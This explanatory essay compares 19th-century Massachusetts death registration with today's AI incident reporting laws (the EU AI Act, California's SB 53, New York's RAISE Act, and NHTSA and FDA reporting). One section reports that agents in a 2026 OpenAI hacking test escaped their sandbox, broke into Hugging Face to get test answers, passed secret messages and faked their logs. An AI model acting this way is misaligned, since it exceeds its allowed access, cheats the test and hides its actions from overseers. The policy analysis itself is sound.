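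Supporters of a common list have two good replies. First, a category can create a duty. The AI Act's deadline for a report depends on the kind of harm, so a company and a regulator who classify an event differently may also disagree about whether the report was late. Second, Sidhu and colleagues themselves say that analysis across many incidents requires a common taxonomy, so their position allows extra taxonomies but still needs at least one that covers everything.

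### Causes as evidence in court

A list of causes is of little use if the people who know the cause won't write it down. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, tries to explain why companies have not shared their incidents as he had hoped when he began the database eight years earlier. A plaintiff who sues a company must show harm to win damages, and a file of AI incidents records harms. The plaintiff can demand that file through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each party must hand over relevant documents.

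Companies face a real risk of liability. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about two thousand similar suits were waiting on the outcome. McGregor thinks this risk makes the companies best able to explain AI failures the most reluctant to document them.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI, finds evidence of the same behaviour in cyber insurance. Insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and suppress investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

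A required field for the cause would force a company to write something, but its lawyers could choose the vaguest true answer. Some vagueness is also unavoidable, because a company can't always find the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers that asks for an analysis of root causes only "as far as possible". Companies would otherwise have to invent causes they could not find, but this limit makes it hard for a regulator to distinguish a company that failed to find the cause from one that stopped looking.

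One entry on the 1847 list of causes of death, "malpractice," had this weakness. The committee wanted the attending physician to certify the cause, so a doctor whose malpractice had killed a patient would have had to report it himself, and few probably did.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. He suggests that governments begin with security incidents, which companies and officials are already used to sharing. This approach may well make products safer, but it would postpone any general public record of AI failures.

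Supporters of compulsory reporting usually reply with the example of aviation. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites a European regulation of 2014 that combines compulsory and voluntary reports with a "just culture", in which people are not punished for honest mistakes they report. Authorities must also remove identifying details. The paper suggests similar protection for reports under the AI Act.

The parallel is limited because a promise not to punish an employee does not stop an injured customer from suing the company. Removing names may not help much either, because only a few companies make the largest AI systems and a description of the failure may be enough to identify one of them. Legislators could keep the reports out of court, but then injured people might lose evidence they need. The independent investigators that Dixon and Frase propose would avoid part of the problem, but only for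 significant incidents.

### Common facts and optional causes

A possible compromise is to require the basic facts and leave the cause optional. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from an American advocacy group, comes close to this for a voluntary system. It recommends forms that accept as much information as possible but require very little, and a legal guarantee of confidentiality. Reporters could reveal their identity only to the staff.

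The AI Incident Database already works roughly this way, and its records give some idea of the drawbacks. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* that nearly all records had the core facts, such as the date, the system, the organisation using it and the people harmed. Most reports had none of the optional labels for causes and kinds of harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* makes its fields on how a failure happened compulsory, partly to fill this gap.

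A language model can add missing labels later, as MIT's does, but only from what the report contains. The compiler in Boston had the same limitation when a cause of death was recorded as "bilious affection."

The template by Sidhu and colleagues handles this better than an optional field would. Reporters first describe what the system did, without explaining why. They must then answer a separate question about suspected causes, but may tick several or choose "unknown". An "unknown" at least shows that the reporter considered the question, which a blank does not. Companies could still use it to evade the question, but a regulator could see which ones chose it unusually often and ask them why.

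An AI incident form that requires a suspected cause but accepts "unknown" follows the Act of 1842, which excused the clerk only from recording what he could not learn. A form that makes the cause optional is closer to the law of 1835.

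## How complete the Massachusetts records became

In their first returns under the 1842 Act, the clerks outside Boston gave no cause for 1,264 of 7,538 deaths, or 16.8 per cent. Gutman estimates that about 30 per cent of the state's deaths that year, and about 70 per cent of its births, went unregistered. If causes were missing as often in Boston as elsewhere, clerks recorded a cause for fewer than six in ten of all deaths in the state.

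By 1900 only one or two per cent of deaths went unregistered. A legal duty to report had existed throughout, so that duty alone cannot explain the improvement.

### How Gutman estimated the missing deaths

A register doesn't show the deaths its clerks missed, so Gutman had to use other evidence, which for Boston came from later years with better records. The city returned only 19 births in the first year but 4,886 in 1849, so he concluded that at least 4,000 children had been born there in 1842. Its registration of deaths was almost complete by 1855, and he thought it had probably been nearly as good in 1842.

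To find out who was reporting deaths, Gutman read the towns' yearly accounts. Towns paid a fee for each return, so the accounts show who had sent any. He explains in an appendix that he sorted 304 towns and cities into six groups by population, drew candidates at random from each group and kept 37 with usable documents. He also added Boston, Lowell and Salem. Towns that printed good accounts were probably better than average at registering deaths too, so the sample may overstate how complete registration was in the rest of the state.

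In its report to the Massachusetts Legislature, the committee of 1849 estimated that 18,000 people had died in the latest year. The returns recorded 11,346 deaths, so by that estimate 37 per cent were missing. Gutman's figure for that period is 36 per cent. The agreement is encouraging, although about 2,280 of the committee's missing deaths were a guess.

A more direct test is to collect the names of dead people independently and look for them in the register. Lohr (2025), in *Vital Statistics During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*, describes how federal officials later did this with names from rural mail carriers and others. They admitted a state to the national death-registration area only if its files contained 90 per cent of the names. States then began to collect reports of deaths from postmasters, mail carriers and the clergy, which improved their registers but meant the test was no longer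 independent. In the mid-1920s the Census Bureau switched to sending postcards to households. Likewise, if a regulator used news reports to fill gaps in an AI register, it could no longer use them to test how complete the register was.

### The first returns and Shattuck's alternative

John Bolles, the Secretary of the Commonwealth, sent out forms six weeks after the Act passed. Clerks heard of the law only at the end of April 1842, and in May they had to report on the previous twelve months, most of which came before the law. Bolles wrote repeatedly to those who were late, and by February 1843 he had returns from 276 of the 311 towns and cities. About as many deaths were missing in the second year, so the short notice does not explain the gaps.

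Clerks who sent good returns had usually looked for the deaths themselves by canvassing the town, consulting the records of sextons (the caretakers of churches and graveyards) and questioning doctors. Other clerks pointed out that the law required householders to report deaths to them. Some posted notices or had the law read at town meetings and, when that had little effect, urged Bolles to prosecute the townspeople. If that was impossible, they wanted the authority to take a census, a fee of more than eight cents an entry, and a law requiring sextons to report.

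Bolles put much of the blame on the clerks and wanted heavier penalties for more people. Shattuck's *Letter to the secretary of state* proposed controlling burials instead. According to Gutman's summary, the plan put burials under town officials, as the rejected bill of 1842 had done, and added a requirement that the attending physician certify the cause of death and the certificate reach the town clerk before anyone could bury the body. A family needs a burial within days, so whoever arranged it would have had a pressing reason to get the certificate. AI failures have no obvious equivalent. A company can usually repair its system and carry on without anyone's permission, so a regulator would have to find another step that cannot go ahead without a report.

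Shattuck's letter hardly mentioned fines. Gutman infers that he thought them useless because no official, and certainly no town official, would prosecute. The committee that Shattuck chaired in 1849 partly supports this inference. It complained that because any fine went to the town, nobody had much reason to bring a case, and it proposed giving half the money to whoever sued. But it also proposed fines of 20 to 100 dollars for negligent clerks, so Shattuck had evidently not given up on fines, though he doubted that officials would enforce them.

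### The 1844 law and Boston's missing returns

The legislature ignored most of this advice. Its law of March 1844 made the school committees, which already surveyed school-age children every year, responsible for collecting births and paid them five cents a birth. Sextons had to report their burials to the clerk each month, also for five cents. The law set no penalty for a school committee that did nothing, and many refused to take part. In some of those towns the clerk collected the births himself and claimed the committee's five cents on top of his own eight. The share of births that went unregistered fell from 70 to 50 per cent, partly because of this increase in clerks' pay, which the legislature had not intended.

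Death registration, by contrast, became less complete. Sextons were sending returns in fewer than a quarter of the communities whose accounts Gutman examined. Boston had a larger effect, because its clerk stopped sending returns to the state even though the city kept collecting excellent death records. The clerk risked only the same ten-dollar fine as before. The share of the state's deaths missing from the returns rose from about 29 per cent to 46 per cent and stayed there for three annual reports. Gutman says the share would not have changed if Boston's returns had been included.

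A register of AI incidents would face the same risk if most reports came from a few large companies. Even if one of them kept excellent internal records, the public register could still be missing a large share of incidents.

The returns that did arrive became more complete at the same time. Outside Boston, the share of registered deaths with no stated cause fell from 14.2 per cent in 1843–44 to 6.5 per cent the next year. One possible reason is that in 1844 the state gave every town a uniform record book with a column for each fact. The system would have seemed to be improving if judged only by missing entries, even though the state now received records of barely half its deaths.

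### A fall in deaths that never happened

If 15,000 people die in a state every year, a register that is 71 per cent complete contains 10,650 of these deaths. If completeness falls to 54 per cent, as it did in Massachusetts excluding Boston, the register contains 8,100. Recorded deaths have then fallen by 24 per cent, although just as many people have died. At this lower completeness, an epidemic could raise the true number by 31 per cent, to about 19,700, and the recorded total would still be only about 10,650.

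Better reporting can make deaths appear to rise. In 1849 the completeness of death registration in Massachusetts rose from 64 to 87 per cent, enough to raise recorded deaths by 36 per cent with no change in the true number. People in the state were expecting cholera that year. Outside Boston, registered deaths were 35 per cent higher in 1849 than in 1847–48, then fell by 16 per cent in 1850. Disease and better reporting may well have each caused part of the rise. Gutman found that readers complained that they could not tell from the state's annual reports whether a sudden change in the total meant an epidemic or better registration.

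An analyst who knows what fraction of deaths was registered can correct the count by dividing by that fraction. In the example, 8,100 divided by 0.54 gives 15,000 again. But Bolles and Shattuck could only guess that at least half of births and deaths were going unregistered. The true figure for deaths was probably about 29 per cent. If they had corrected the example's 10,650 registered deaths by assuming that half were missing, they would have got 21,300, which is 42 per cent too high.

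The error can be worse in a rate, because its two numbers may be incomplete to different degrees. Infant mortality is the number of infant deaths divided by the number of births. If 150 of every 1,000 infants die, and clerks miss 30 per cent of the deaths and 70 per cent of the births, the register shows 105 deaths among 300 births, or 350 per 1,000, which is more than twice the true rate. Eriksson, Niemesh and Thomasson (2017) found a milder form of this bias in American figures from before 1950. In the South, 15 to 25 per cent of African-American births went unregistered, which made infant mortality look higher than it was.

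### What the 1849 law changed

With cholera threatening, the legislature appointed Shattuck's committee in January 1849 and passed a new law in May. Town clerks now had the authority and the duty to find out about births and deaths themselves, though large towns and cities could appoint a registrar to do this instead. The law doubled the sexton's fee for reporting a death to ten cents, raised the clerk's fee for a birth to twenty cents, and cut the clerk's fee for a death from eight cents to five. It also raised the penalties for clerks and sextons. The legislature dropped a section that would have made towns appoint undertakers with the sole right to bury the dead, and voted it down when Shattuck introduced it as a separate bill.

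The share of deaths that went unregistered fell from 36 to 13 per cent within a year. Gutman attributes almost all of this to towns that had previously sent no returns, above all Boston, where the new city registrar resumed them. The committee's figures support this. Of the deaths missing from the state's returns in 1847–48, 4,373 were in Boston's county. The committee guessed that only about 2,280 of the missing deaths, or 13 per cent of all deaths, had not been registered anywhere. Boston's return to the system was therefore enough to produce the whole improvement. The law still deserves some credit, because it created the registrar's post.

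The recording of causes of death hardly improved. Outside Boston, 6.1 per cent of registered deaths had no stated cause in 1849, down from 11.1 per cent the year before but up from 4.6 per cent in 1846–47.

By 1850 only ten towns were sending no returns, and repeated letters from the Secretary's office brought in the last of them by 1858. The remaining gaps were in the towns' own records:

- Farming families still buried their dead on their own land, often without telling the clerk.
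- Coroners held inquests into violent deaths but had no duty to report them.
- Sextons and undertakers were returning deaths in only about half of the communities.
- When a family took a body to another town for burial, each clerk assumed that the other would record the death.

This last problem was substantial. Of the 40 people who died in Milton in 1866, 26 were buried elsewhere. A similar problem could arise when one company develops an AI system and another deploys it, unless the law specifies which of them must report. Asking both to report is safer if somebody removes the duplicates. The Secretary's staff could do that easily after 1849, because each return gave the places of death and burial.

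About 15 per cent of deaths went unregistered in 1850 and no more than three or four per cent in 1869. Gutman could not connect the decline to any one of the laws passed in between. The decline may have been the combined effect of those laws, or clerks and undertakers may have got used to the system of 1849.

### "Teething", "old age" and the medical certificate

Once most deaths were being reported to the state, doctors and statisticians began to examine the causes that clerks had recorded. Some entries were of little use for studying disease. Clerks attributed children's deaths to "teething" and sometimes to "old age", and they used "consumption" for almost any death that followed a slow wasting away.

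In 1857 the Secretary sent clerks a booklet containing the American Medical Association's classification. He also advised them to describe the cause of death as fully as they could and leave the sorting to his staff. Afterward, the records showed fewer "unknown" causes and more deaths attributed to diseases such as pneumonia. The advice could not help much when the clerk had only a relative's account of the death.

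A law of 1859, in force from 1860, required physicians to supply a certificate of the cause of death if a clerk asked within fifteen days. Another provision required undertakers to register a death before the burial, but only "when practicable". Neither did much good at first. The law did not oblige clerks to ask for certificates, and an inquiry by the State Board of Health in 1876 found many towns where no physician had ever received a request. Many physicians who were asked refused because the state offered them no fee. They also resented that the law gave a quack's certificate the same standing as their own.

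In 1870, outside Boston, almost five per cent of registered deaths still had no known cause. Another 6.4 per cent were put down to "old age", 1.9 per cent to "infantile diseases", 1.2 per cent to "debility" and 1.2 per cent to "teething". Together these entries made up about 15 per cent of registered deaths. Not all of them were the clerks' fault, since the national list of 1847 had included "old age" as a separate class.

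Massachusetts made the medical certificate compulsory in 1878, with some exceptions. No burial could take place until the death was recorded, and the clerk could not issue a burial permit without a certificate from the physician, if any, who had attended the last illness. For violent deaths, a medical examiner had to supply the certificate. The law did not explicitly require undertakers to ask for the certificate until 1897, though they already needed one to get a permit. With the 1878 requirement, Massachusetts adopted the main part of Shattuck's plan about 35 years after he proposed it.

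The recorded causes of death soon became more precise. "Unknown" fell from 3 per cent of deaths in 1877 to 2.3 per cent in 1879 and never exceeded 1.8 per cent after that. Over the same two years, "teething" fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per cent, while cancer rose from 1.8 to 2.7 per cent and peritonitis from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. Gutman takes these increases as the best evidence that physicians were now supplying the causes, since laymen seldom used such terms. Some vague entries remained despite the certificate, and "old age" stayed at 5.6 per cent.

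The new rule also inconvenienced undertakers. Within a few days of a death, an undertaker had to visit the physician, then the local board of health to have the certificate approved, and then the clerk. Fewer than one community in ten had an office where he could regularly find the clerk. Boston's undertakers organised a statewide petition in 1880, but the legislature did not act until 1888, when it let the boards of health issue the permits themselves.

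### Who knew, who was paid and who could be punished

Successive laws moved the duty to report a death from the family to officials, and then to the people who handled the burial.

| Law | Who had to find or report the death | Payment for each death | Sanction | Deaths missing from the state's returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1842 | Households, to the clerk | Clerk 8 cents | Small fines | About 29% |
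| 1844 | Sextons, monthly | Sexton 5 cents, clerk 8 cents | Small fines | 46%, later 36% |
| 1849 | The clerk himself, and sextons | Sexton 10 cents, clerk 5 cents | Larger fines | 13% in 1849, 3–4% by 1869 |
| 1878 | Undertakers, before the burial | Undertaker 25 cents, physician nothing | No burial permit | 1–2% in 1900 |

Fines probably did little to make the records more complete. The Secretary first asked for the prosecution of a town in 1869, when Charlton failed to return its births, and by then the register of deaths was already almost complete. The threat of a fine may have worried some clerks, but in 27 years they had not seen the state carry it out. Undertakers were also hard to discipline. A law of 1872 ordered every town to license them and threatened negligent undertakers with the loss of their licence, but perhaps only a quarter of the towns that had not licensed undertakers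 before did so in the next three years.

The effect of payment is easiest to see in the registration of births. In 1880 the legislature required physicians and midwives outside Boston to report the births they attended, but did not pay them to do so. Physicians refused, and the records became no more complete. In 1883 the legislature added a fee of 25 cents. Gutman checked the accounts of 33 towns and cities and found that physicians and midwives began to report in 16 of them in 1883 and in eight more in 1884.

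Boston came under the same rule in 1889, but its council at first refused to pay the fee. Physicians and midwives reported only 421 of the 12,650 births the city registered that year. In 1893, after the physicians protested and a new registrar wrote to them about the law, physicians and midwives reported 10,938 of 14,602 births.

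## What AI reporting laws now require, and in what terms

AI reporting laws have had much less time to develop than death registration had in Massachusetts. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, counted only four jurisdictions that had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. General-purpose AI means models that people can use for many tasks, such as those behind chatbots. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. China's rule concerns illegal content, which a system can produce without malfunctioning.

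Two older American reporting schemes also cover AI failures, one for crashes of cars that drive themselves or assist the driver and the other for harm from medical devices. Their forms are more fixed than those of the new laws.

| Duty | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | How the report gives the cause | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Providers | Death and other listed serious harms | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | The Act has no list of causes | Reports go to national authorities |
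| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | The Act has no list of causes | Reports go to the EU's AI Office |
| California | Developers of frontier models | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Free text, with no question about the cause | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
| New York, from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | The same four kinds | 72 hours | A brief description | Reports are exempt from the public records law |
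| US, automated driving | Companies named in the order | Crashes above a set severity | 5 days, or monthly | Fixed answers about circumstances, and a narrative | Individual reports, some with the narrative withheld |
| US, medical devices | Manufacturers and hospitals | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either | Usually 30 days for manufacturers | Codes and a narrative | A searchable database |

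### Two duties in the European Union

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to report serious incidents to the national authority that supervises the market. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, a provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for any other serious incident. It may send an incomplete report and add the results of its investigation later.

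Article 73 requires the provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider therefore has to form a view about the cause before it knows whether it must report. The Massachusetts clerk had to report a death whether or not he knew its cause.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an online copy of the text, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The European Commission used the same date when it published draft guidance and a draft form for consultation in 2025. In November of that year, however, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for most of them and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other laws already regulate. The original date is therefore a poor guide to when reports will arrive in any number.

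The draft form has five sections, starting with administrative information and details of the system, according to the law firm OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. Banks and other financial firms already report major computer failures under a separate EU law. The law firm A&O Shearman points out that, under the draft guidance, they need to file an additional report under the AI Act only if the incident affects fundamental rights, as when a system discriminates between loan applicants.

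This saves banks from reporting the same failure twice, but it will distort the AI register. The register's entries for banks will be almost entirely discrimination and privacy cases, so a reader could conclude that AI in banking rarely fails in any other way. European officials could correct for this only if financial supervisors marked which of the computer failures reported to them involved AI.

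The other European duty covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". Article 55 requires their providers to track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, part of the Commission. The draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover these models, and the Commission published a separate template for them. The voluntary code of practice for such models adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

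According to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may reassure a company about the Commission, but not about the lawsuits that McGregor thinks keep companies quiet.

### The same definition in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as broadly trained models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

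- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or theft or alteration of them, if this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

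A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. The model must do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer does not have to explain why the model failed.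 It may amend the report if it learns more, but it does not have to, so the state may never learn the cause.

SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice. The definition in its whistleblower section, used to determine which employees are covered, also includes thefts of model weights that cause only property damage. Developers do not have to report such thefts, but the law protects employees who work on preventing them.

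Every frontier developer must report, but the fine of up to a million dollars applies only to "large" developers, those with yearly revenues above 500 million dollars. Smaller developers face no penalty for failing to report, as was true of the school committees of 1844.

Members of the public can report incidents too. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal for both the public and developers. The office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. California exempts all these reports from its public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals for the legislature and the governor.

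New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on the same day. An earlier version tied reports to a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, is closer to California's law (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It authorizes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to make rules.

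New York's deadline is 72 hours, so a company that must report to both states will have to meet that deadline. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), these reports are also exempt from the public records law. The state opened an online portal for large developers to register on 10 November 2026. A week later its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

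Registration gives New York a list of the large companies that ought to report, much as the Secretary of the Commonwealth had a list of towns. But the Secretary expected a return from every town each year, so he could see which ones were missing. A developer that has had no critical safety incident sends nothing, so a developer that is hiding one looks the same. California could fix this easily. It already requires large developers to send summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks they have assessed from using their own models internally. It could require them to state in the same document whether they have had an incident.

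### An attack that did not have to be reported

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It switched off some safety filters and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. Agents running on the models exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI said its agents were responsible.

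California did not require a report of the attack. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. That was the closest California had come to a public count of reports in the law's first year.

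Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined the definition, which Illinois shares with California and New York. Most of it requires death, injury or enormous damage, and the attack caused none of these, so only the clause on deception was left. The test was meant to measure hacking in a controlled environment, so the attack on a real company arguably fell outside what it was designed to elicit. But it was not clear in July whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The hardest condition to meet was that the incident showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

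In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that resolved part of this uncertainty. According to Mission Local's summary, the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 of them found the message board and 700 joined the attack. This looks much more like deception than what was public when Snow spoke, but it does not settle the question of catastrophic risk.

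The threshold is flawed because OpenAI's lawyers needed an investigation of how the agents behaved to know whether they had to report, and a regulator would hope to get such an investigation from the report itself. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report whenever an event is unexpected, reveals advanced capabilities in areas such as hacking or biology, or exposes a security failure. A company could usually judge this within days. But "unexpected" would need a definition, or companies could avoid reporting by claiming they had expected an event.

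The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own within days, and that none of the incidents triggered SB 53. In September, CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* described further voluntary disclosures.

The public therefore learned more that summer from what companies chose to publish than from the reporting law. But OpenAI also limited what it published, restricting the review by METR and Redwood Research to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, though it had noticed irregular activity in May. The two organizations also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

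*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, argues that California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. On 18 November, the Governor recommended more incident reporting, citing "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped their testing environments (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature has not yet enacted the recommendation.

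The three states now share a legal definition, which supporters of common terms have long wanted, but for now the numbers it lets them compare will mostly be close to zero.

### Crashes with the system switched on

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, ordered more than a hundred named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. The order covers self-driving cars and cars with driver assistance that steers and controls the speed while a person supervises. A crash can be reportable if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

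The order is the closest of the AI rules to death registration because the duty to report depends on facts that a company can usually establish from the car's data. The company does not have to decide whether the system caused the crash, which removes the easiest excuse for not reporting.

The same method would be harder to apply to other kinds of AI. For a chatbot, a comparable rule might require the company to report the death of any user within a week of a conversation. Among hundreds of millions of users, most such deaths would be unrelated to the chatbot, and the company would not hear of them anyway.

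NHTSA's form has fixed answers for the type of road, the weather, the light, how the car was moving, what it hit and how badly anyone was hurt, plus a space for a narrative. It has no code for why the software made a mistake, so an analyst can count crashes at night but has to read the narratives to find out how many involved a car that failed to recognise a pedestrian. NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold the narrative as confidential business information, and Tesla has regularly done so.

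In about the first ten months, companies reported 392 crashes with driver assistance in use and 130 involving self-driving cars. These figures partly reflect how much each company knew about its cars' crashes. Some manufacturers receive data from the car after a crash, while others learn of crashes mainly from customers or the police. The best-informed company may therefore appear to have the worst record, just as a Massachusetts town appeared to have more deaths if its clerk went looking for them.

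NHTSA had amended the order three times by June 2025. The third amendment gave companies five days to report a serious crash, instead of the original one. It also excused them from reporting minor self-driving car crashes with damage of $1,000 or less, and driver-assistance crashes where the only sign of severity was that a vehicle needed towing. A fall in reports after this amendment could therefore come from the new thresholds.

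Unlike Massachusetts, NHTSA has enforced its rule. In October 2023 a self-driving car operated by Cruise struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash but left out the dragging. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. NHTSA could prove the omission because there was video of the crash, which is rarely available when an AI system gives bad advice or rejects a loan application.

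### What device codes miss

Medical device reports have the most detailed vocabulary of these schemes. A manufacturer must normally tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days if its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again, a requirement that covers many near misses. If the danger calls for urgent action, the manufacturer must report within five working days.

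Hospitals have a separate duty to report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. A death can therefore reach the FDA even if the manufacturer does not report it. But Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers submit 90 per cent of the reports in the FDA's central database under mandatory requirements. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year.

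The person filing a report picks codes from separate lists for what went wrong with the device, which part was involved and what happened to the patient. Other lists cover how the manufacturer investigated, what it found and what it concluded. A manufacturer can therefore record early on that a pump stopped, and add weeks later that a battery had failed.

These lists were made for devices in general. If an AI program that reads chest scans misses a tumour, the hospital can accurately choose a code for an incorrect or inadequate result, but the same code would fit a badly calibrated thermometer. The code does not show whether the program was trained on too few similar scans or whether the hospital's new scanner produced images that the program could not read.

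*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley et al., 2024) reviewed 429 reports on devices that use AI. In 108 of them (25 per cent), the AI had possibly contributed to the problem. Another 148 (34 per cent) contained too little information for even a reader who went beyond the codes to establish whether the AI was involved, let alone how it had failed.

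*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined FDA reports on roughly 950 devices with AI functions and concluded that the existing system was inadequate for assessing their safety and effectiveness. More codes would help with part of this, but not much with a program whose accuracy slowly declines as a hospital's patients change, because no single case shows the decline and nobody may think there is an event to report.

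A required list of codes is therefore not enough by itself, even with a legal duty and a public database behind it.

### Thresholds, near misses and who receives the report

Wei and Heim compared reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Mandatory reports in these industries generally cover severe harm and usually go to regulators. The threshold for reporting has to be low enough to catch new dangers, but not so low that officials receive more complaints than they can handle.

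A reporting requirement also has to be hard to get round. Wei and Heim describe research by Kesari on state data-breach laws. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then did not report cases in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1 per cent fewer consumer complaints about breaches. California's exception for behaviour that a test is designed to elicit could create a similar loophole, since AI companies test their models constantly and write their own descriptions of the tests.

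Kesari also found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1 per cent on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Death registration had no such direct effect, because recording a death does not change how a disease behaves. An AI reporting law, like the breach laws, might do some good even if its statistics are poor.

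Near misses are far more common than disasters. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18 per cent minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1 per cent major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 times as many near misses as harmful events. If AI is at all similar, California's definition leaves out most of the events engineers could learn from. Other industries usually collect reports of near misses through voluntary schemes that do not punish the people who report them.

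Whether people report voluntarily depends a good deal on who reads the report. The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, had NASA run it, and NASA has no regulatory power over airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since it began in the 1970s.

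NASA's voluntary reporting scheme for aviation has been hard to copy. NASA also runs a confidential scheme for near misses on the railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined it. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing, because they compete fiercely, are reluctant to share details of their models, and have almost no unions, which help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes.

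AI developers report on their own incidents and can be blamed for them. Massachusetts hardly had this problem, because nobody blamed town clerks for the deaths they recorded. This is why Wei and Heim think a single system can seldom be used both to learn about safety and to hold companies responsible. California's choice of an emergency office looks like a weak attempt to separate the two purposes, since SB 53 also lets the attorney general, who enforces the law, pass incident reports on to other agencies. New York does not try to separate them and has put its office inside a regulator.

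Both states will depend heavily on what developers tell them. In aviation, the regulator hears from more people. An estimated 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach its reporting systems, according to a study described in Wei and Heim's longer 2025 version. Most reports come through one main channel, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic control staff supplied 7 per cent of all reports and added information to another 7 per cent. For AI, the people best placed to report incidents, apart from developers, are the businesses that use the models and the companies that AI agents attack. Hugging Face, for example, was the first to announce the July breach.

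Adding channels, however, makes the results harder to total, as in American cybersecurity, where 22 agencies run at least 45 federal reporting requirements that sometimes duplicate each other.

### Looking for a burial permit

None of the AI reporting duties has a checkpoint like the burial permit, so a company that fails to report an incident will be held accountable only if someone finds out.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to tell the authorities about a serious incident before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. Engineers usually want to change a faulty system quickly, so this gives them a reason to report first. But they don't need an official's permission to make the change, and the rule applies only if the provider accepts that a serious incident has happened.

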